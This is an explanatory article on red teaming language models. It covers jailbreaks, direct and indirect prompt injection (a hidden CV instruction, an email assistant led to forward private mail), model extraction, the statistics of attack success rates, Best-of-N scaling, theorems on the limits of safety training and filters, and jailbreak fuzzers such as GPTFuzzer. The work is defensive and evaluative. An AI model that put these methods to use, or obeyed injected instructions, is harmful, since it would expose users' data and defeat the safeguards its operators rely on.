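# Red teaming of language models: fuzzing, prompt injection and model theft tested with replicas

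## What it means to red team a language model

Red teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose, with permission, to find its failures before someone hostile does. The target may be the model alone (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) or a whole product built around it, such as a customer-service chatbot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming a little more loosely, as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

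### From war games to chatbots

Accounts of the origin of the term "red team" differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal term to the US military of the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also traces the red to the Soviet enemy. Both accounts may be true, since American planners could have adopted an older colour scheme that happened to fit.

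The method entered computer security in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do similar work. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, quotes a cybersecurity definition of a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack"; without the authorisation, the same acts would be an intrusion.

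*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of AI-enabled attacks, proposed applying red teaming to AI. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public red teaming exercise up to that time.

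Red teaming has a broader meaning for language models than for networks. A network red team tries to gain access it should not have. A red team for a chatbot may do that too, but more often it provokes the model into saying something false, harmful or forbidden, through the same text box that customers use. Some researchers think the field has narrowed its view as a result. Majumdar and colleagues complain that testers look for flaws in models and neglect the products, organisations and users around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the older security practice, whose teams should also test the parts of a system that are not AI. Those parts matter because a careful product may limit the damage from a model that fails badly by itself, while even a fairly robust model can do a lot of damage if it has access to a mailbox.

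### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a predictor of text. Its developer collects an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting each next token. During this stage, called pre-training, the model picks up whatever the text contains, including things the developer doesn't want it to repeat. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one.

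Vassilev and colleagues set out the later stages, using the pipeline that OpenAI built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. People write a small, high-quality set of ideal replies, which can include polite refusals of harmful requests. The developer trains the base model to predict these replies (supervised fine-tuning).
2. People compare alternative replies to the same prompt and mark which is better. From these comparisons the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives any reply a score.
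3. The chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training program shifts the weights towards replies with higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The model learns a tendency to refuse from the examples in this procedure, but no one installs a rule that says "never answer this". The knowledge behind a harmful answer can still be in the weights, and someone who holds the weights can even remove the refusals with further training.

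A learned tendency may also fail to cover inputs unlike the training examples. An alignment gap is a kind of input or use on which a model's trained safe behaviour does not hold. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways such gaps arise. First, safety training may cover fewer kinds of input than pre-training did, so the model understands a request in an unusual form but has never learned to refuse it in that form. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, give the example of GPT-4, whose safeguards attackers could bypass by writing in languages with little training data. Second, two habits the model has learned conflict, typically following the user's instructions and refusing, and a skilled attacker phrases the request so that the model follows the instructions.

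Developers often add separate filters that check the user's input or the model's output and stop the exchange when they detect something harmful. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target the filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

When someone types a question into a product built on a language model, the product's software combines it with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and any material the product has fetched, such as web pages or emails. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens and computes what is likely to come next.

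Vassilev and colleagues liken this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the comparison misleads people about defence. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database beforehand which part of a query is data, and the database engine will then never execute that part. A language model has no equivalent setting. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the file telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

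Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in that text. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. But the model learns this priority from examples, just as it learned to refuse, so there is the same risk of gaps. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges, and thinks the problem may never be fully solved. His argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't prove that every future design will be vulnerable, but it is a strong reason to design products on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

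### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction

A red team can attack a model's safety training, attack the channel through which the model gets its instructions, or try to steal the model itself.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is usually the user, who wants the forbidden answer. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start over with each question.

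A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides those of the developer or the user. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when the attacker hides it in data that the model will read, such as a web page, a CV or an email. The literature does not fully separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack, and note that an indirect injection can contain one. A jailbroken model produces something it should give to nobody, whereas an injected instruction may call for an ordinary act, such as forwarding a message, that is wrong only because a stranger requested it. Refusal training therefore does little to stop such instructions, and the victim is often the user who trusted the assistant.

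Extraction means recovering a model's behaviour, reasoning or parameters by querying it. Many companies sell access to a model's answers and keep its weights secret, so a good copy is worth money. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for information about architecture and parameters. They cite experiments in which Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models and worked out the secret width of their internal layers, along with one of the layers itself (up to symmetries). An easier method is to collect many of the target's answers and train another model on them. The result is a replica, also called a surrogate, a substitute or a student. A red team can build one to measure how much of the target's ability a thief could copy. It can also look for attacks on the replica, which it fully controls, and then try them on the original. Vassilev and colleagues note that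 extraction is often a step towards other attacks, partly for this reason.

### Writing down a threat model

A report that a model resisted attacks means little unless the reader knows what the attackers could do. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they can see and control, and what resources they have. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists it among the things a team should define for any exercise, along with the artefact under test, the vulnerability in question and the criteria for success.

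Goals vary widely. An attacker may want forbidden output, private data, a corrupted answer for somebody else, or simply a service that stops working. Access varies just as much, and it changes which methods are open:

- With queries only, the attacker sends text, reads the reply and tries again. This is the position of an ordinary customer.
- Some services also return output probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each candidate token was. The attacker can then see whether a failed attempt came close, which a bare refusal conceals.
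- With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the chance of the desired output and follow that calculation step by step. Purpura and colleagues observe that such attacks tend to yield meaningless strings, which filters for improbable text commonly catch, but that a few of these methods have also worked on closed models.

An attacker may also control some of the documents the model reads, which is enough for indirect prompt injection. The attacker's budget includes queries, money, working time and skill. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

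Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish early snapshots without safeguards, models with some or all of the planned safeguards, and the deployed product with its monitoring and enforcement. Tests on an early snapshot can reveal what a model is capable of, but they don't show how safe the finished product is.

Take an email assistant that a company gives to its staff. It reads incoming mail, searches the mailbox, drafts replies and can send them without asking. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a malicious message could cause such an assistant to forward private mail to an attacker, or to send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's address book. A threat model for the forwarding attack, with invented numbers, might read:

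- Attacker: an outsider who knows one employee's address.
- Goal: to get a confidential contract out of the employee's mailbox.
- Can see: nothing of the employee's assistant, neither its replies nor its system prompt. The attacker can, however, subscribe to the same product and watch how it behaves on a practice mailbox.
- Can control: the text of the emails that he sends.
- Can spend: one week, 2,000 queries to the practice copy and five emails to the real mailbox.
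- Success: the contract arrives at an address outside the company. A draft that the assistant never sends does not count.

Each line of the threat model affects the result. For example, if an attack works once in a thousand attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five emails has about a 0.5% chance of success, while one who sends five thousand has more than a 99% chance. Other attackers of the same assistant need separate threat models. An employee who wants it to write a fraudulent letter is attempting a jailbreak, and a competitor who collects its replies to train a replica is attempting extraction.

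The written version also shows where a defence could go. David C recommends a rule, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule the assistant could not send anything while handling a stranger's email, even if the email had fully fooled the model. A red team that tested only the model would miss whether the system enforced this rule.

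### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A red team changes its questions as it learns, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can rerun it and put the same questions to different models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names this adaptability as the main advantage of red teaming, since testers can design inputs for the particular system and look for its worst behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers most useful where a capability is so new that no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows what a good one would measure. The testers' discoveries can later become benchmark questions.

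Flexibility makes the results harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. It adds that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Fixed tests also have limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that benchmarks of modest size can give good evidence about frequent harms, but that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

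*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation has blurred the boundary between red teaming and benchmarking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated red team as an attacker model that writes inputs, a target that responds to them and a judge model that labels each attack a success or a failure. Many such systems send the judge's verdict back to the attacker, which revises its input and tries again. The output is often a single number, the attack success rate, which looks like a benchmark score even though the attacker wrote different inputs for each target.

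### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers learn about these attacks from theory, controlled experiments, human exercises and reports from deployed systems. A theoretical result holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but it is hard to know whether a real product meets them. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the target, the threat model and the judge, then vary one thing at a time. This can establish causes, but often on small models or simulated offices that differ from the products people use.

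Human exercises, from small expert panels to public competitions, bring ingenuity that automated attackers may lack, but a second group may find different problems. Reports from deployed systems, such as disclosures by security researchers and accounts of real incidents, come closest to showing the harm that red teaming is meant to prevent. They seldom include the number of failed or unnoticed attempts, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often an attack works.

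Experiments, exercises and incident reports can all produce a worst-case finding, which describes the most serious failure a capable attacker can obtain rather than the average result. One reproducible success establishes that the failure is possible under the stated threat model, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use or whether a stronger attacker would have found something worse.

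## What statistics and theory say about attack results

Red teams usually report how often an attack works as an attack success rate, a term that covers two quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of all tries that succeed. The rate per goal is the share of harmful requests on the team's list for which at least one try succeeds, so it grows with the number of tries. If a team tries each of 100 requests 50 times and gets 60 harmful answers from 20 of the requests, the rate per attempt is 1.2% and the rate per goal is 20%.

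Papers sometimes compare one kind of rate with the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens this to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different things.

### Errors made by the judge

Every success rate also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce a badly wrong rate. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 1% of attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes (its sensitivity, or recall) but wrongly flags 3% of the failures (its false positive rate). In 10,000 attempts, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real successes and 297 of the 9,900 failures. The team reports 387 successes, a rate of 3.9%, and about three quarters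 of them are false. If the attack truly worked half the time, the team would report 46.5% with the same judge, and only about 3% of the flagged successes would be false.

A team that knows both error rates can correct for them on average. It subtracts the false positive rate from the observed rate, then divides the result by the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which here recovers the true rate of 1%. But at low rates, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the result greatly. A team that assumed 2% would calculate a true rate of 2.1%, and one that assumed 4% would get a negative number.

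Real judges can be much worse than this imaginary one. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight published evaluation methods on one dataset. The method from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar caught 98.6% of the real successes, but only 29.1% of the answers it flagged were real successes (its precision), because it tended to count any agreeable-sounding answer, even if it didn't fulfill the request. The method from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, had a precision of 52.7%. These percentages would change on another dataset, because precision falls as real successes become rarer.

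Judge errors can also put attacks in the wrong order. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that an attack with a higher true success rate can get a lower reported rate if the judge errs differently on the two attacks' answers. Attacks that rely on many tries benefit most from false positives. If a judge's false positives are independent and occur at rate f, the chance of at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. At 3% and 100 tries, that is 95%, even on a goal that the attack never achieves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which Best-of-N had the best reported rate but fell to last place after a correction for the judge's precision.

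Attack results also depend on what counts as a success. Many benchmarks have counted any answer that isn't a refusal and seems to fit the request. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) was an early attempt at a stricter measure. Its judge scores whether the model refused, how convincing the answer is and how specific it is, so empty or useless answers get low scores.

An answer can be convincing and specific and still be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) examines 154 deliberately inaccurate answers that models gave instead of refusing. A recent Gemini model using StrongREJECT's rubric labelled 95.5% of them successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues built an alternative called SEAV, which splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step, checks that the steps come in a workable order and scores whether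 someone could follow them. SEAV accepted 42.2% of the same answers, a clear improvement but still a lot of errors.

Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to answers labelled as successes in four existing benchmarks. It rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the answers sampled from three benchmarks, and none from the fourth. The samples were small (49 to 77 answers each), and the researchers present the rejections as disagreements with the old labels, not as proof that the labels were wrong. On a separate set of human-labelled answers, StrongREJECT and SEAV were almost equally accurate. SEAV can also accept instructions that are too vague to use.

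The right standard depends on what the team wants to know. A wrong recipe for a weapon is of little use to an attacker, so it should not count in an estimate of how much dangerous help a model provides. But the model has still failed to refuse, and Wu and colleagues accept that a team may want to count every such failure for the most serious requests.

### Repeated attempts and clean records

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with the same probability p. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* works this out for p = 1%. The chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, even though the model is equally hard to attack each time.

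The same formula shows how much a tester can conclude from a run of failures. If n attempts have all failed, the largest p still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failures, for example, the tester can say that the success rate is probably below 1%. (This is a one-sided bound. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the exact two-sided form to work out how many unanimous votes a voting defence needs before it can claim a true majority; the answer is six. For a run of failures the two-sided form gives about 3.7/n.)

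Even if testing bounds the success rate at 1%, an attacker could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 300 attempts. A tester needs many more than n tries to confidently rule out a failure that an attacker could reach in n tries.

Neither formula holds as it stands when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who reads each reply and rewrites the next prompt may be far more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, so 1 − (1 − p)^k has no single p to use. More basically, the 3/n bound applies only to the source from which the tester drew the prompts. Suppose one prompt in a billion breaks the model. Three million random prompts will almost certainly miss it. The tester will then correctly conclude that fewer than about one random prompt in a million breaks the model, but an attacker who can work out which prompt does so needs only one attempt.

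Repeating an attack can also achieve less than the formula predicts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate after N draws is meaningful only if the draws are different attempts, which requires either the attack to vary the prompt at random or the target (or its defence) to behave randomly. If a tester sends the same text a thousand times to a system that always gives the same reply, the thousand draws amount to one attempt. The paper recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses for each goal and dividing by the number of draws.

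### Why an average rate misleads

Even when attempts are independent, the average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many goals an attacker achieves over repeated attempts. Two models can both average 1%, for example, if every goal on model A has a 1% chance per attempt, while on model B a tenth of the goals have a 10% chance and the rest can't be achieved at all.

| Attempts per goal | Goals broken, model A | Goals broken, model B |
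|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish these models. For a given average success rate p, the share of goals broken after many attempts is highest when every goal is equally vulnerable, because uneven vulnerability means more attempts are wasted on goals that have already been broken. Putting p into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore tends to overstate the share of goals broken after k attempts. But it can also hide a serious weakness, since an attacker whose goal is among the vulnerable tenth on model B will succeed within a few dozen attempts.

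This happens with real models too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports an experiment that tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average one-shot rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts changed a great deal. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

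### Power laws in Best-of-N

The best-known experiment on repeated attempts is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). Their program alters a harmful request at random and sends it to the target, repeating this until a judge flags a harmful answer or the budget runs out. In text, it changes capitals and scrambles or replaces characters. It needs only the target's replies. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and reviewed by hand every output that the judge flagged. They counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

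With up to 10,000 attempts per goal, the method broke 89% of the goals on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, 100 attempts broke 41%, while a single plain request broke 0.6%. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the way success grew with the number of attempts is of more lasting interest. Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate per goal followed a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once most goals have been broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the left side.

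The pattern is odd, because the chance that a single goal survives k attempts, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline in the data for individual goals and traced the power law to differences between goals. After k attempts, most goals with a success probability well above 1/k have been achieved, so the survivors are mainly those with a probability below about 1/k. If the share of goals with a success probability below any small x is proportional to x^b, the share of survivors is roughly proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law.

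Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success probabilities has this shape near zero. This result also explained an exception in the original data. The attack succeeded on every request to Llama 3 8B within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in average success, which was faster than a power law.

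The explanation suggests a way to forecast the success rate at a large number of attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from a small number of attempts per goal. Increasing the attempts from n to N then multiplies the share of unbroken goals by (n/N)^α, where α describes how many very hard goals there are. With invented values, if 60% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will remain unbroken after 1,000. From 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

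It is less certain that the curve is a power law over longer ranges. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reported that it turns into exponential growth when N is large. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that this change may come from the limited size of the datasets. Any finite list has a hardest goal, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve follows that goal's exponential decline. Biroli also finds that the exponent is not constant but rises gradually with the number of attempts. A model with roughly log-normal success probabilities, fitted on at most 100 variations of each request, predicted results at 10,000.

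If Biroli is right, a forecast from a straight power law will tend to underestimate a persistent attacker's success. Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 attempts to forecast success at 10,000. Their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they did come out too low on the models where the attack ended up most successful. However, Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding noise directly to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary customer cannot do. None of these curves describes an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

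### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that a model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand, and this useful information would be lost if the tester recorded only "refused".

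The method estimates the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts by extending the trend from the highest among 100 and the highest among 1,000. It first converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that the highest score will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores from the test prompts.

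Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000. A tester who saw only refusals from 1,000 prompts could not have predicted this increase.

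To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against the rest. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

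Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a failure is coming, but they can't estimate it precisely. Each forecast also rests on only ten data points, so it varies with the choice of test prompts. More importantly, the forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and say that real attackers may. The method is therefore better suited to harms that might arise from a huge number of similar requests than to harms that require someone to invent a new attack.

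### Can a prompt always undo the training?

Statistics can estimate how often a known kind of attack works, but some researchers have tried to prove that certain kinds of defence can never be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues did this for safety training in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A scoring function rates the behaviour in any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Safety training makes α small, but they assume it does not make it zero.

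In the proof, each prompt sentence that is typical of the ill-behaved source raises the probability, under the model, that the text comes from that source, and so shifts the continuation towards it. If β is the minimum average amount of evidence per sentence (a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are), then about log(1/α)/β sentences make the two sources equally likely. The theorem states that a prompt of length (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the worst level that the ill-behaved source guarantees.

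The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models of the LLaMA family. With these values and ε at 0.1, the required prompt is about one to seven sentences long. A protective system prompt increases this length in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best-behaved of n answers adds only (log n)/β. In conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker needs more text.

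The assumptions are demanding, because the ill-behaved source must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract such a source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained substitutes. Llama 2 13B chat drifted towards bad behaviour at about the predicted rate, but the behaviours they tested were "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration". The experiments do not cover whether prompting can get a model to give correct, detailed instructions for something it hardly knows about, which seems less plausible than prompting it into a bad attitude.

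The result also doesn't rule out defences outside the mixture. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, and it doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt before the model reads it.

### Can a filter catch every harmful prompt?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that such filters also have a limit. Their argument uses the time-lock puzzle from cryptography. A sender can create one quickly, but opening it takes a long series of steps that even many computers running in parallel cannot shorten. In the standard version, the solver must repeatedly square a number modulo the product of two large primes, while the sender has a shortcut because she knows the primes.

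The attack in the proof works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a time-lock puzzle will unlock it.
2. A text generator makes random choices as it writes. The attacker replaces these random choices with the encrypted request and its puzzle, which look random, so the resulting text looks like an ordinary innocent prompt.
3. The filter, which has much less computing time than the model, cannot open the puzzle or distinguish the text from an innocent prompt.
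4. The model recovers the hidden choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

A theorem shows that if time-lock puzzles exist and there is a large variety of innocent prompts to hide among, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can stop this attack while still letting innocent prompts through. It is reasonable to assume the filter is faster, because one as powerful as the model would be expensive to run and would itself need checking.

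The weak point is step 4. Ball and colleagues prove that a model exists for which filtering fails, and they construct that model to decode the hidden message. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that flaws in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a fair reason not to trust a filter completely, but it is not evidence that any deployed model would decode such a prompt. The proof also gives no estimate of how often a real filter fails against real attackers.

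Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, and this one holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But it requires harm that is computationally hard to recognise. They agree that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the answer, and such a filter could stop the response to a disguised request that the input filter had let through. Their theorems also cover only filters that treat the model as a black box, so developers could still monitor the model's internal computations.

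## Experiments with fuzzing

Fuzzing is an automated way to look for a prompt that breaks a model, since a proof that one exists doesn't help anyone find it. A fuzzer alters an input, runs it, keeps the altered version if it looks promising, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

### From software to language models

Computer scientists have fuzzed ordinary programs since 1990. To find bugs in a program that opens image files, for example, a tester starts with a few valid images (the seeds), changes some of their bytes (mutation), opens the changed images in the program (execution) and checks whether it crashes (the oracle). An image that causes a crash is a finding. Many fuzzers, such as AFL, also keep any image that makes the program run code no earlier image had reached, because changing it further may expose a bug deeper in the program. The share of the code that the tests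 have reached is called code coverage.

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the fuzzing of language models:

- The seeds are prompts. Often they are jailbreak templates that people have shared online, with a gap for the harmful request.
- The mutation operators are usually instructions to another language model to reword, lengthen or combine prompts, since random changes to the characters would soon turn the text into nonsense.
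- A selection rule decides which prompt to alter next.
- Execution means sending the prompt to the target and reading the reply.
- The oracle is the judge.

Code coverage is a poor guide for fuzzing a language model. A typical model performs the same sequence of calculations whether it refuses or complies, so a prompt that nearly works doesn't reach any new code. The simplest replacement is to favor templates that have already worked, since they may work on other requests, but this gives the fuzzer no guidance until one succeeds. Output probabilities are more informative because they show near misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, describe a random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used these probabilities and handmade templates to reach a 100% success rate on several models, with up to 10,000 queries per request. Many services hide the probabilities, so some newer fuzzers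 use a second model to estimate how close a prompt came to working.

None of these signals measures how much of the target's behaviour remains untested. A fuzzer may stop finding failures because the model is robust or because the search is stuck.

### GPTFuzzer

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, took up fuzzing after an observation about ChatGPT. An update had made it resist a known jailbreak template, but the template worked again once they added some text at the beginning. Their fuzzer automates this kind of repair. It starts with 77 human-written templates, and one round goes as follows:

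1. The selection rule picks a template from the pool.
2. ChatGPT alters it in one of five ways: writing a new template in the same style, merging it with another template, adding text at the start, shortening it or rephrasing it.
3. The program inserts a harmful question and sends the whole prompt to the target.
4. The judge labels the answer. After a success the new template joins the pool, and after a failure the program discards it.

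The rounds continue until the query budget runs out or the fuzzer meets its goal. Step 4 is stricter than the rule in software fuzzing because it adds nothing to the pool when a template almost works.

To build the judge, Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 ChatGPT answers by hand and trained a small language model on most of them. The model caught 94.1% of the successes in the other 1,540 answers and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the failures. GPT-4 did slightly worse and took 87 minutes instead of 37 seconds, while matching against a list of typical refusal phrases caught only 34.3% of the successes. These are good results for the time, but all the test answers came from ChatGPT replying to human-written templates, so the judge may make more errors on other targets and on templates invented by the fuzzer.

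The best human-written template worked on 99 of 100 questions against both ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna 7B, which left the fuzzer almost nothing to improve. Llama 2 7B was harder to break. The best template worked on 20 questions, and all 77 together worked on 54. The researchers allowed the fuzzer 500 queries for each of the remaining 46. They report success rates above 90% on both ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when the fuzzer started from templates that had failed. These models are now obsolete, but nearly every later fuzzer has copied or modified the fuzzer's loop.

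### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer has to divide its queries between templates that have worked before and templates it has hardly tried. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. A common solution gives each seed a score equal to its success rate so far plus a bonus, √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries for that seed. The fuzzer then picks the seed with the highest score. Take three seeds with 23 tries between them:

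| Seed | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| C | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The fuzzer chooses seed C by a narrow margin, even though C failed on its only try, because one failure is little evidence of a seed's quality. If C fails again, its score drops to about 1.26 and the fuzzer chooses B next. Seed A has the most successes but is not chosen yet, because its 20 tries already give a fair idea of its quality.

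GPTFuzzer uses a slightly different formula, which multiplies the bonus by a constant c, doubles the logarithm and divides by n + 1 instead of n. With c = 1, the scores are about 0.85, 1.95 and 1.77, so the fuzzer picks B. Such details matter most in the early rounds, and a budget of a few dozen queries may cover only those rounds.

Yu and colleagues worried that this rule would favour an early success and its descendants and neglect the rest of the pool. They preferred a tree search, in which each new template sits below its parent and the fuzzer walks down from the top, taking the best-scoring branch at each fork. They made two changes to spread the search more widely: the walk may stop early at random, so that older templates get another chance, and a success deeper in the tree earns a smaller reward.

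### More operators and fewer queries

Later systems changed almost every part of the loop. FuzzLLM builds its jailbreak prompts from templates, according to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026). *PAPILLON* (2024) starts with an empty pool instead of existing jailbreaks, tailors its mutations to each question and uses a two-level judge.

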